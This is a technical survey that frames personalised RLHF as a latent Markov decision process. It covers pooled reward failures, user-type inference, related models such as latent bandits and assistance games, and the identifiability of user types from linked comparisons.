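# Personalised RLHF as a latent Markov decision process: inferring unobserved user types and the assumptions this needs

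## Background: one reward for everybody, hidden user types, and latent MDPs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to write down, such as a helpful tone or the right amount of detail. The standard method fits one numerical measure of quality, the reward, to everybody's judgements. Personalised RLHF drops the single reward and assumes that each user has a hidden preference type, which the system must infer from the user's choices and replies. When the type stays fixed over several turns, the problem is a latent Markov decision process (latent MDP), a model that researchers had studied for conservation, tutoring and web advertising before RLHF was applied to chatbots.

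### Comparisons, a reward model and a policy

RLHF for language models starts from a model that already follows instructions. Developers then collect comparisons, in which a person reads a prompt x and two responses and marks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people find this much easier than writing an ideal answer.

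In the second step the developers turn the comparisons into a reward model, a function r(x, y) that gives response y to prompt x a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference in reward:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 about 0.73, and a gap of 3 about 0.95. The developers pick the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding the same amount to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and comparisons can determine rewards only relative to one another. To build the reward model, developers often take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number.

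The third step is policy optimisation. A policy π(y | x) is the language model seen as a rule that gives each response a probability. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term penalises movement away from the starting model π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, the policy can drift to responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model. The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r(x, y)/τ), then rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

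In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces the method to a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. It is now one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert says it is mostly used for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify. These are the matters on which users differ. The best length for an explanation, for example, may depend on who reads it, unlike the correctness of a proof.

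The reward r(x, y) does not take the person judging as an input. Liu and colleagues call this the assumption of homogeneous feedback, meaning that the same probability model produces everyone's labels.

### Two kinds of user and one reward

Suppose a chatbot answers each question twice, once briefly and once at length, and asks the user to pick one. The two answers are equally good apart from length. Half of the users pick the shorter answer with probability 0.8, and the other half pick it with probability 0.2.

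Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user of the first type gives the shorter answer a reward advantage of ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, about 1.39. For a user of the second type, the advantage is −1.39. A pooled reward model fits a single reward function to everybody's comparisons. In the pooled data, the shorter answer wins with frequency 0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.5. The best-fitting advantage is the value at which σ equals this frequency, which is zero. The pooled model therefore predicts that users are indifferent, even though every user has a preference. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this result.

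This error then affects policy optimisation. With equal rewards, the factor e^(r/τ) is the same for both answers, so training does not change the starting model's mix of short and long answers. With each type's own reward and τ = 1, a model that started with an even mix would learn to give 80% short answers to one half of the users and 80% long answers to the other half.

An uneven split is hardly better than an even one. If 60% of users lean towards short answers, the pooled frequency is 0.56 and the fitted gap is 0.24, which mildly favours brevity for everybody, including the 40% who want the opposite. In the position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses the same proportions for direct and heavily qualified answers, and argues that the pooled method serves an "average user" who may not exist.

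Some experiments assume that users fall into a small number of types. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates 60 raters in three equal groups. One group wants answers of 20 to 35 words, another wants 60 to 90, and the third wants technical answers of 40 to 60 words. The first two groups choose consistently 85% of the time and the technical group 80%. The experimenters programmed these groups, so the study is no evidence that real people fall into groups. PRISM is a dataset of feedback from 1,500 real participants in 75 countries, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites it as showing that preferences over chatbot answers are subjective and depend on context. This supports the claim that people disagree, but does not by itself show that they fall into a small number of types.

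A simpler explanation of disagreement is that some annotators are careless. Several of the models that Liu and colleagues review give each annotator a reliability parameter β and write the choice probability as σ(β · (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))). A small β makes a person's choices closer to random. But no positive β can turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.2, because everybody in this model still ranks the answers in the same order. The model therefore needs different rewards for users who reliably want opposite things.

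With more than two responses, pooling amounts to a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states the result for any distribution of rival responses, so the ranking can change with the responses that developers include in the comparisons.

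A Borda count measures how often a response wins, which may not reflect how much it matters to the people who wanted it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 80% of users are high-income, that each of them loses 1 unit of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and that each low-income student gains 10. Mentioning the grant then produces an average gain of 1.2 units per user. But if all users pick the answer that suits them better, 80% of the comparisons go against the grant, and RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. This exposes the disagreement, but adapting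 the answer to each student also requires finding out which kind of student is asking.

### From MDP to latent MDP

Finding out takes more than one turn, and the standard model for decisions over several turns is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has sets of states and actions, a transition rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward r(s, a). It is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. In Lambert's introductory example of a thermostat, the state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over an episode of H steps, where H is the horizon.

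In standard RLHF, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends after that response, so the horizon H is 1 and there are no transitions. In a multi-turn conversation, the state is everything both sides have written so far, the action is the system's next response, and the user's reply determines the next state.

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent cannot see the state but receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. *MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) gives the full definition, which adds to an MDP a set of observations, an observation rule and an initial belief (a probability for each possible state). The best action may depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The belief, updated by Bayes' rule after each step, summarises that history without loss.

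A latent MDP is a POMDP in which the hidden part never moves. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, define it by M candidate MDPs with the same states and actions, and mixing weights w₁, …, w_M that sum to one. At the start of each episode the environment draws candidate m with probability w_m. The agent interacts with that candidate for H steps, and nobody reveals m. The goal is the policy π that maximises

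Σₘ wₘ · Eₘ[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

where Eₘ is the expectation when candidate m is the true one. The policy maps the history so far, and not merely the current state, to an action. The belief over candidates starts from the mixing weights and the first state. After action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r, it becomes

b′(m) = b(m) · Pₘ(s′, r | s, a) / Σₖ b(k) · Pₖ(s′, r | s, a)

For personalised RLHF, an episode is a stretch of interaction with one user, and m is the user type. Kwon and colleagues use numerical rewards, whereas a chat system observes the user's choices and replies. The same belief update works with the probability of the observed choice. The running example has two user types (M = 2), each with weight 0.5. If a new user picks the shorter answer on the first turn, the belief that they are the first type rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

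The example also shows how much the history helps. A policy without memory has a 0.5 probability of giving a random user the length they would have picked. Suppose instead that the system offers both lengths once and then always gives the one the user chose. It guesses the type correctly with probability 0.8, so the probability that it gives the length the user would have picked is 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68. If the system knew the type, this probability would be 0.8. With H = 1 there is no history to use, so the advantage disappears.

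Chadès and colleagues prove that even when the hidden variable never changes, exact planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, as hard in the worst case as for POMDPs in general. However, a fixed type keeps the belief small, with one number per candidate, which makes approximate planning feasible when M is small.

### One model under several names

Chadès and colleagues called their version the hidden-model MDP. The hidden variable was which of four models, each supplied by a different expert, correctly described how a population of Gouldian finches, a threatened Australian bird, would respond to four ways of managing threats. The managers had to protect the birds while learning which model was right. A year later, *Sample Complexity of Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Brunskill and Li, 2013) studied a sequence of tasks, each drawn without a label from a finite set of MDPs. Its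 list of applications already includes people who come in types: honours, standard and remedial students in a tutoring system, and customers for targeted advertising.

The closest ancestor of personalised RLHF is the contextual MDP from *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015). The motivating example is a content website that can't identify a visitor, because cookies may be missing or a child may be using a parent's tablet. The site has to infer the type of visitor from the pages visited, then adapt its content and advertisements. The proposed method clusters past visits into K models, explores for a while with the new visitor, classifies the visitor, and then exploits the matching model.

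Two features of that paper limit how far its results apply to personalised RLHF. To keep the analysis simple, Hallak and colleagues let the contexts differ in their transitions but share the same rewards. Personalised RLHF usually needs the reverse, a reward-mixing MDP, whose candidates share transitions and differ in rewards. The experiments also used episodes far longer than any conversation. With five contexts, 100 states and two actions, clustering failed completely when episodes were shorter than about 4,000 steps, even with more episodes, and succeeded almost every time at 8,000. However, the algorithm had to distinguish whole tables of transition probabilities, which is a much larger task than detecting a preference for short answers.

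Operations researchers arrived at the same formulation through medicine, where different data sources yield conflicting models of a disease. *Multi-model Markov decision processes* (Steimle, Kaufman and Denton, 2021) generalises the MDP to several models of rewards and transitions. Slides by Denton (2023) state one version of the goal as finding a single policy that performs well on a weighted average of the models. Such a policy need not identify the true model. Kwon and colleagues note that, with M types, the best policy without memory achieves at least 1/M of the reward of the best history-dependent policy, or at least half when there are two types.

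Kwon and colleagues gave the first regret analysis under the name latent MDP. Regret is the reward an agent loses, while learning, relative to some reference policy. Hallak and colleagues had measured it against an agent that knows the context from the outset. By that measure, the site loses some reward on every new visitor before it can identify them, so regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors however well the site learns. Kwon and colleagues instead compare the learner with a planner that has the right M models but must still infer which one it faces. Against this fairer standard, regret per episode can shrink towards zero, but only under extra assumptions, because in the worst case the number of episodes required grows exponentially with M.

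### What a personalisation method has to settle

Most work on personalised RLHF does not use the term latent MDP. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, write the problem as one MDP with N reward functions, one per person, and keep each person's comparisons in a separate dataset. A latent MDP also covers new users, for whom we don't know which reward function applies.

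Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, treat personalising a tutoring chatbot for such strangers as a contextual dueling bandit, in which a learner repeatedly shows two options and observes which one wins. The problem also fits the latent-MDP description, because each session is an episode of 24 questions and the student's preferences stay fixed throughout. For each question the system picks two of six teaching styles, and the student chooses between the resulting answers. The system started without any data, learned from completed sessions what students tend to prefer, and used that as its initial belief about the next student. On students and topics kept out of development, it removed 44 to 48% of the avoidable regret of showing random pairs. A reference policy that had the best weights for each student from the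 first question would have removed nearly twice as much. All the students were language models playing a role. Their choices matched those of two of the researchers 74% and 73% of the time, while the two researchers agreed with each other 69.6% of the time. The simulated judgements are therefore plausible, but the fixed preferences were part of the experimental design.

Any such method raises three questions: what is hidden, how the system infers it, and how much data the inference takes. The hidden variable may be one of a few user types, or a user vector, a short list of numbers that places each person on several scales at once. To infer it, the system can apply Bayes' rule to a fitted model of each type, or train a network to turn a handful of past choices into a vector. Variational preference learning takes the second approach, as does *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized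 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which then conditions the language model on the vector. The inference needs data from enough users to learn which types exist, and enough turns with a new user to place them among those types before the conversation ends.

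## Writing the personalisation problem down as a latent MDP

When the environment is a person talking to a chatbot, the definition of a latent MDP leaves four choices open. A developer has to decide how long an episode lasts, which parts of the model vary with the user type, whether the types form a short list or a continuum, and what the system observes. The running example fills in the definition like this:

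- There are two types. Type 1 prefers short answers, type 2 prefers long ones, and each has weight 0.5.
- The state is the conversation so far. If nothing but length matters, a single state is enough.
- The actions are to give a short answer or a long one.
- The reward is 1 if the answer has the length that the user would have picked, and 0 otherwise. For type 1 this happens with probability 0.8 after a short answer and 0.2 after a long one. For type 2 the numbers swap.
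- The transition adds the user's next message to the conversation.
- The horizon H is the number of questions the user asks before leaving.

### What counts as an episode

The environment draws a new user type at the start of every episode, so choosing an episode length means assuming how long a user's preferences last.

The shortest possible episode is one prompt, as in standard RLHF. This suits existing datasets, but the system never gets to use what it learns about a user. *Tractable Optimality in Episodic Latent MABs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2022) points out that an ordinary bandit algorithm, which learns only each action's average reward, is already optimal in this case.

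If each episode is one conversation, it is more plausible that a user's type stays fixed, and the developer needs no records of past users. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) train a chatbot this way in *PB-GRPO*, using simulated dialogues of up to eight rounds. Their 32 hidden preference types include people who want patient listening and people who want practical advice. The drawback is that one conversation contains little evidence about the user's type. In the running example, one observed choice identifies the type with probability 0.8, three choices with probability 0.90 and five with 0.94. Each conversation also starts again from the mixing weights, so a returning user is treated as a new one.

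A user's whole history offers far more evidence, but some hidden variables don't last that long. *UPSHIFT* (2026) uses all of a user's sessions, though it allows that a user's goals may change even within one conversation. In *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), the hidden variable is the user's goal in the current task, which will probably be different tomorrow, whereas a taste for short answers may last for years. *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) lets the hidden state stand for either a task or a preference, and redraws it for each session even when the same user comes back.

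When a user returns, a developer could also start from the belief at the end of the last conversation, mixed with some of the population average in case the user has changed. This is sensible, but a model in which a user's type can change is not strictly a latent MDP.

### Rewards only, or replies as well

If user types differ only in their rewards, the problem is a reward-mixing MDP, which Kwon, Caramanis and colleagues study in *Reinforcement Learning in Reward-Mixing MDPs* (2021). A developer then needs only one model of how conversations unfold, plus a model of what each of the M types likes. This case also has theoretical guarantees that latent MDPs in general lack.

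But the assumption also means that users of all types reply in the same way, so a reply carries no information about the user's type. Suppose instead that after a long answer a type 1 user asks for a shorter one with probability 0.3, and a type 2 user with probability 0.05. If the request comes, the belief in type 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.05), or 0.86. If it doesn't, the belief falls to 0.42. In a reward-mixing MDP the two probabilities would have to be equal, so they would cancel in Bayes' rule and the belief would stay at 0.5. The agent can then learn about the user only from the rewards it observes. An assistant that never observes rewards therefore needs a model in which the types reply differently, or some other form of feedback.

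Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, let both replies and rewards depend on the user type. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* lets them depend on the user's goal and calls the model a POMDP. This model can also be described as a latent MDP because the goal stays fixed during the conversation.

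A latent MDP requires a model of how each type of user talks. People with the same goal may phrase their requests very differently, and a system that treats every curt message as a sign that the user wants short answers will confuse manner with preference. Wang and colleagues build this difficulty into their simulation by assigning each hidden preference to four simulated people who differ in temperament and situation. Written as a latent MDP, the simulation has 128 candidate types for 32 preferences, because anything that affects a user's replies is part of the hidden type, even if it doesn't affect what the user wants.

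### A list of types or a vector

Most latent-MDP theory assumes M discrete types, for which Bayes' rule updates the belief exactly. Planning still requires a lot of computation. Kwon and colleagues give a running time exponential in M for a standard approximate method that works on a grid of possible beliefs.

Real tastes combine, which can make a list of types very long. Puech and colleagues built several test groups of simulated students, and in one of them the profiles mix seven traits, such as tone, answer length and style of explanation. That gives 3,072 possible combinations, and a list of types would need an entry for each. Their model instead describes each student with seven numbers. Six are the student's general liking for each of the six teaching styles, and the seventh measures how closely the student's choices follow another model's scores for how well a style suits the question.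 This description is compact, but it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

In the running example, the continuous version replaces the two reward advantages of 1.39 and −1.39 with a number z that can take any value. The belief becomes a probability density over z. When the user picks the short answer, the system multiplies the density at each z by σ(z) and rescales. The result usually has no exact formula, so methods approximate it. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes variational preference learning (VPL), in which a neural network computes the approximation from a few of a person's comparisons.

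The two options can also be combined. Puech and colleagues allow any population of vectors, including a handful of fixed types, and their algorithm learns a mixture of clusters with some spread inside each. A discrete variable doesn't help if it has too many values. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies an assistant that helps people build houses in the game Minecraft without access to the plan. The possible plans are discrete, but there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ of them, so a neural network has to predict the plan from the history.

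### What the system observes

Comparisons are the usual choice, and they fit the Bradley–Terry model directly. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) describes RLHF as an MDP without rewards in which the algorithm can ask human evaluators for preferences. When the evaluator is also the customer, asking can worsen the service they receive. In the running example, offering both lengths guarantees that one of them is wrong. Puech and colleagues count the regret of both displayed answers, so even a policy with perfect knowledge of the student incurs regret, because it must show a second-best answer next to the best one.

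With ratings, the system can show one answer at a time. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, cover both ratings and comparisons. In their model, the agent never sees the reward, only feedback whose distribution depends on the reward of one response or on the difference in reward between two. The model also lets the person's internal state change, which a latent MDP does not. They prove that the obvious way to convert a method for ratings into one for comparisons fails to keep regret low when both responses count towards it. Ratings are also ambiguous, since a low score may come from a bad answer or from a harsh rater.

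Every conversation that continues supplies another user message, which can be collected without extra effort. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) aims to train on these follow-up messages alone, without labels or ratings. This requires an assumption that connects messages to satisfaction. *UPSHIFT* assumes that when a user's message contains feedback, the response after it satisfies the user more, on average, than the response before it. This can fail in a particular conversation, because the model may misunderstand the feedback or the user may have moved on to the next part of the task.

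Inferring a type from messages takes more than this average tendency, because Bayes' rule needs the probability of each message under each type. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) makes the same point about robots, whose updates about a person's goal depend on the person's whole policy, not only on the action observed. If the assumed policy is wrong, more messages may make the system surer of the wrong type.

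### When the full model is unnecessary

Some personalisation problems have no latent variable. In *From Correctness to Preference* (2026), the system receives a user profile at the start, and the profile and the request together determine the initial state. This gives an ordinary MDP for each user, so the system does not need to maintain a belief about the user's type.

A second simplification applies when the user stays the same but the system's answers don't influence later prompts. Each answer then affects only the reward and what the system learns. This is a latent bandit, which is a latent MDP with one-step decisions and a persistent hidden type. In the version that Hong and colleagues study, the system learns each type's rewards from past data and only has to identify the type once a user arrives. Their regret bound over n rounds grows with the square root of the number of types, whereas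 a standard bandit's grows with the square root of the number of actions. The difference is large for a system with thousands of possible recommendations and ten kinds of user.

The running example is a latent bandit as long as the length of one answer doesn't affect the next question. The tutoring problem of Puech and colleagues is also a latent bandit, with comparisons in place of observed rewards and a vector in place of a type. This simplification fails when an answer changes what comes next, and the model then needs transitions. For example, a student who receives the full solution has no reason to attempt the exercise, and a clarifying question may bring no immediate reward but make the next answer better.

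A third simplification keeps the hidden variable but drops planning under uncertainty. In VPL, the clearest example, Poddar and colleagues learn a reward r(s, z) that depends on the hidden user vector z, then train a policy π(a | s, z) that takes z as an input. The only extra requirement over standard RLHF is several comparisons known to come from the same person. An episode may still have many steps, but once the policy is given z, the problem is an ordinary MDP.

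A policy trained with the user's type as an input doesn't learn to hedge when the type is uncertain. Suppose there are two types, and the system assigns probability 0.6 to the user being type 1. A short answer is worth 1 to type 1 and 0 to type 2, a long answer is worth the reverse, and a short answer with an optional longer explanation is worth 0.7 to both. The answer with the optional explanation is the best choice, since the short answer has an expected value of 0.6 and the long answer 0.4. But the policy never learns to give it, because a plain short or long answer is better whenever the type is known. Training also gives the policy no incentive to ask clarifying questions. Poddar and colleagues do choose informative comparisons to show a new user, but this step is separate from the policy's own decisions.

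EM-DPO, a method that trains policies directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, makes a similar simplification with discrete types. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes it as learning the distribution of user types and a policy for each type at the same time. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing a single-winner election with a multi-winner system. Someone still has to decide which policy a new user should get.

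### Rewards that the assistant never sees

The largest gap between the theory and a deployed assistant is that the assistant doesn't observe its reward. In the latent MDP of Kwon and colleagues (2021), the policy and the belief update both use the rewards observed so far, whereas a chatbot gets only "thanks", a follow-up question or silence.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by supplying rewards only during training. Wang and colleagues use a language model as a judge, which receives the simulated user's hidden preference and scores the whole dialogue. The chatbot receives neither the preference nor the score during the dialogue. With their training method, 64% of dialogues with unseen simulated users succeeded, compared with 55% for the standard algorithm they modified. No human checked the judge's scores. The chatbot also receives a description of the user, and in the published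 example the user's situation nearly states the preference, so the chatbot may infer some of the preference from the description rather than the conversation.

Assistance games formalise this arrangement. The person and the assistant share a reward, but only the person knows its parameters. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, the assistant's history contains states and both players' actions but no rewards, so the assistant has to infer the parameters from what the person does. If the person's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a POMDP, which is a latent MDP because the parameters stay the same throughout an episode. In the Minecraft experiments, a simulated person working alone placed or broke 200 blocks and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, the person needed 158 actions and the pair completed 80%. But the assistant needs a good model of human behaviour to learn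 from, and a chatbot would need one of human conversation. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) offers guarantees for a related problem, but there both agents receive the reward after they act, so the guarantees don't cover an assistant that never sees rewards.

In interaction-grounded learning, the learner never observes rewards, even in training. In the original set-up, from *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (2021), the learner sees a context, takes an action and receives a feedback signal. The signal depends on a hidden reward of 0 or 1, and the learner has to work out which signals mean success. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantees for the case where the meaning of a signal varies with the context, for instance because users react differently to the same result.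 These guarantees cover single-step problems. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extended them to episodes of H steps with one signal at the end, where the reward depends on the context, the final state and the final action.

The 2026 result rests on three main assumptions:

- Once we fix the context, the final state and the reward, the signal does not depend on the final action or on anything earlier in the episode.
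- The learner has a set of candidate reward functions and a set of candidate decoders, which turn signals into rewards, and each set contains the true one.
- Success is rare but achievable. In a given final state, the success probabilities of the K actions add up to at most some B < K/2, and the best action succeeds with probability at least θ, where θ > B/(K − B). The exception is a final state in which every action is equally good, whose value the designer must know beforehand.

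Without the third assumption, swapping success and failure could leave the data unchanged. In the running example, the two actions succeed with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to exactly K/2. A user who likes short answers and writes "thanks" when satisfied then produces the same data as a user who likes long answers and writes "thanks" when dissatisfied. If the system also had two answers that nobody likes, K would be 4 and B would be 1, so the assumption would hold.

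To decode the signals, the learner picks final actions at random and trains a model to guess from each signal which action it took. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the good final state has five actions. One succeeds with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. After a success, the probability that the learner took the good action is 0.9/1.3, or 0.69. After a failure, that probability is 0.03, and the probability for each of the other four actions is 0.24. The learner therefore treats a signal as a success when the model gives one action a high probability. This estimate misses the occasional successes of weaker actions, but it is correct for the best action, which is enough to find the best policy.

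With two further assumptions about the regression step, regret over T episodes grows as T^(3/4), compared with T^(2/3) in the single-step case. Halving the average regret per episode therefore takes about 16 times as many episodes, rather than 8 times. In the five-action experiment, the signal meant the opposite in 30% of the contexts. After 40,000 episodes, the policy received an average reward of about 0.7 per episode, close to the best possible 0.729. On two-turn restaurant and cinema bookings, with wrong options written by a language model, it reached 0.95 out of 1.

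This solves the problem of the unseen reward but not that of the hidden user. The learner observes the context at the start of every episode, so the context would have to reveal enough about the user for the learner to interpret their feedback. The transitions also do not depend on the context. The regret bound grows with the number of states, and the algorithm learns a separate policy for reaching each final state, which is infeasible if every distinct conversation counts as a final state.

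The independence assumption also fits chat poorly. A dissatisfied user may write "too long" after a long answer and "can you say more?" after a short one. These replies depend on the action even when the reward is the same, which the assumption rules out, and they best reveal the user's type. A latent-MDP model of conversation needs context-dependent transitions and feedback during the episode, both of which Zhang and colleagues list as future work.

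### The main methods by the four choices

Most of the papers in the table call their models bandits, POMDPs, assistance games or latent-variable reward models. The latent-MDP description covers them all in the same terms, including two that have no hidden type because the system knows whose reward it is learning or sees the context.

| Method | Episode | What depends on the user | Hidden variable | What the system observes |
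|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent MDP of Kwon and colleagues | H steps | Rewards and transitions | One of M types | States and rewards |
| Reward-mixing MDP of Kwon and colleagues | H steps | Rewards | One of M types | States and rewards |
| Latent bandit of Hong and colleagues | A session of separate prompts | Rewards | One of a few types | Contexts and rewards |
| Dueling bandit of Puech and colleagues | A session of 24 questions | Rewards | Vector | One comparison per question |
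| VPL of Poddar and colleagues | Past comparisons, then a task with the vector given | Rewards | Vector | Several comparisons per person |
| EM-DPO, as described in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* | One prompt | Rewards | One of a few types | Comparisons |
| Separate rewards of Park and colleagues | H steps | Rewards | None: the labeller is known | Comparisons of whole trajectories |
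| Curiosity reward of Wan and colleagues | One conversation | Rewards and replies | User type | Replies; rewards in training |
| PB-GRPO of Wang and colleagues | Up to 8 rounds | Rewards and replies | One of 32 preferences | Replies and a user description; a judge's score in training |
| Assistance game of Laidlaw and colleagues | One building task | Rewards and the person's actions | One of over 10⁴⁰⁰ plans | The person's actions; rewards in training |
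| Interaction-grounded learning of Zhang and colleagues | H steps | Rewards and feedback | None: the context is visible | One signal at the end |

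## Collecting feedback from which user types can be identified

A latent MDP is useful only if we can infer its parameters from feedback, and some kinds of feedback are insufficient in any quantity. The number of labels from each person and the number of options that person chooses between matter most. For example, three comparisons from each of a few thousand people can be enough to recover two user types, whereas even ten million anonymous comparisons may leave the types undetermined.

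### What it means for types to be identifiable

A model is identifiable if different parameters always give different probabilities for the data. With M user types, the parameters are the M reward functions and the mixing weights. The definition assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't account for sampling error or computing time. If a model isn't identifiable, more data of the same kind won't make it identifiable.

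Feedback can't determine which user type is "type 1" and which is "type 2", because swapping their names, along with their weights, leaves every probability the same. Statisticians call this label switching. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, define identifiability so that renaming the types doesn't count as a difference. Label switching doesn't affect predictions, but "type 1" in one training run may be "type 2" in the next.

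Strict identifiability requires that every set of parameters can be recovered. Generic identifiability allows exceptions of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution will almost never be exceptions. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, describe the exceptions as "pathological special cases", but an exception can be a natural population, such as two groups of equal size with exactly opposite tastes. Close to an exception, very different populations produce almost the same data, so telling them apart takes a very large sample.

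### One, two and three labels per user

Suppose each user in the running example compares a short answer with a long one several times, on a new question each time, and the developer records which choices came from the same person. The table gives the probability that a random user picks the short answer every time, for the true population and for three other populations.

| Population | 1 label | 2 labels | 3 labels | 4 labels |
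|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half pick short with probability 0.8, half with 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.260 | 0.206 |
| Everybody is indifferent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 30% pick short with probability 0.958, 70% with 0.304 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.284 | 0.259 |
| 28% pick short with probability 0.9, 44% with 0.5, 28% with 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.260 | 0.212 |

With one label per user, the probability of choosing the short response is 0.5 in every row. Two labels linked to the same user can rule out the possibility that every user is indifferent. If half the users choose the short response with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, a user chooses it twice with probability 0.5 · 0.8² + 0.5 · 0.2² = 0.34, compared with 0.25 if everyone chose at random. The difference, 0.09, is the variance across users in the probability of choosing the short response. With about 110 users, it would equal two standard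 errors.

Two labels still don't determine the types. The third population has a small group that strongly prefers short answers and a large group that mildly prefers long ones, and it gives the same 0.5 and 0.34. A third label distinguishes it from the true population, giving 0.284 instead of 0.260. This gap is much smaller, and a developer using only this frequency would need about 1,400 users for the gap to equal two standard errors.

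The three frequencies are also enough to calculate the types. Call them m₁, m₂ and m₃, and let p and q be the two unknown rates. Both rates satisfy z² = s·z − t, where s = p + q and t = p·q. Averaging this equation over the users, and then doing the same after multiplying it by z, gives

m₂ = s·m₁ − t

m₃ = s·m₂ − t·m₁

With frequencies of 0.5, 0.34 and 0.26, s = 1 and t = 0.16, so the rates are 0.8 and 0.2. The first frequency then fixes the weights at 0.5 each.

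M types have M rates and M − 1 free weights, so there are 2M − 1 unknowns. Each additional linked label supplies one more frequency. Teicher proved in 1963 that 2M − 1 linked labels are enough for yes-or-no answers. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, proved the same for observations of any kind, and showed that for every M there are mixtures that 2M − 2 observations cannot identify. In a latent MDP, an episode with H observed choices supplies H linked labels. Identifying five types may therefore require nine comparable choices per episode, however many users there are.

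The rule has three conditions. First, given a person's type, their labels must be independent and have the same probabilities. Asking the same question three times breaks this condition because people remember their earlier answers. Asking once each about length, tone and detail also breaks it because the probabilities differ between labels. Repeating the same contrast on new questions comes closest to meeting it. Second, everyone within a type must have the same label probabilities.

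The third condition is that there are no more than M types. The last population in the table has three types and matches the true one on all three frequencies. A fourth label per user separates them in principle, and it also rules out every other alternative. This is because the first four frequencies determine the average of (z − 0.8)²(z − 0.2)² over all users, where z is a user's rate. That average is zero in the true population, and it can be zero only if every user has a rate of 0.8 or 0.2. In practice, the fourth frequency is 0.206 in the true population and 0.212 in the three-type one, and a developer using that frequency alone would need about 16,000 users to detect the difference. More generally, *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that 2M linked observations determine a mixture of M types, even when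 the alternatives can have any number of types.

### Richer answers need fewer repeats

Developers can ask each person fewer questions if each answer carries more information. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher prove that, for M types, (2M − 1)/(k − 1) linked answers, rounded up, are enough when the answer probabilities of any k types are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. For yes-or-no answers, k is at most 2. Choosing among three responses allows k = 3, and ranking them allows k = 6 because there are six possible orders. k equals the number of possible answers or M, whichever is smaller, unless the types' probabilities happen to be related in some special way.

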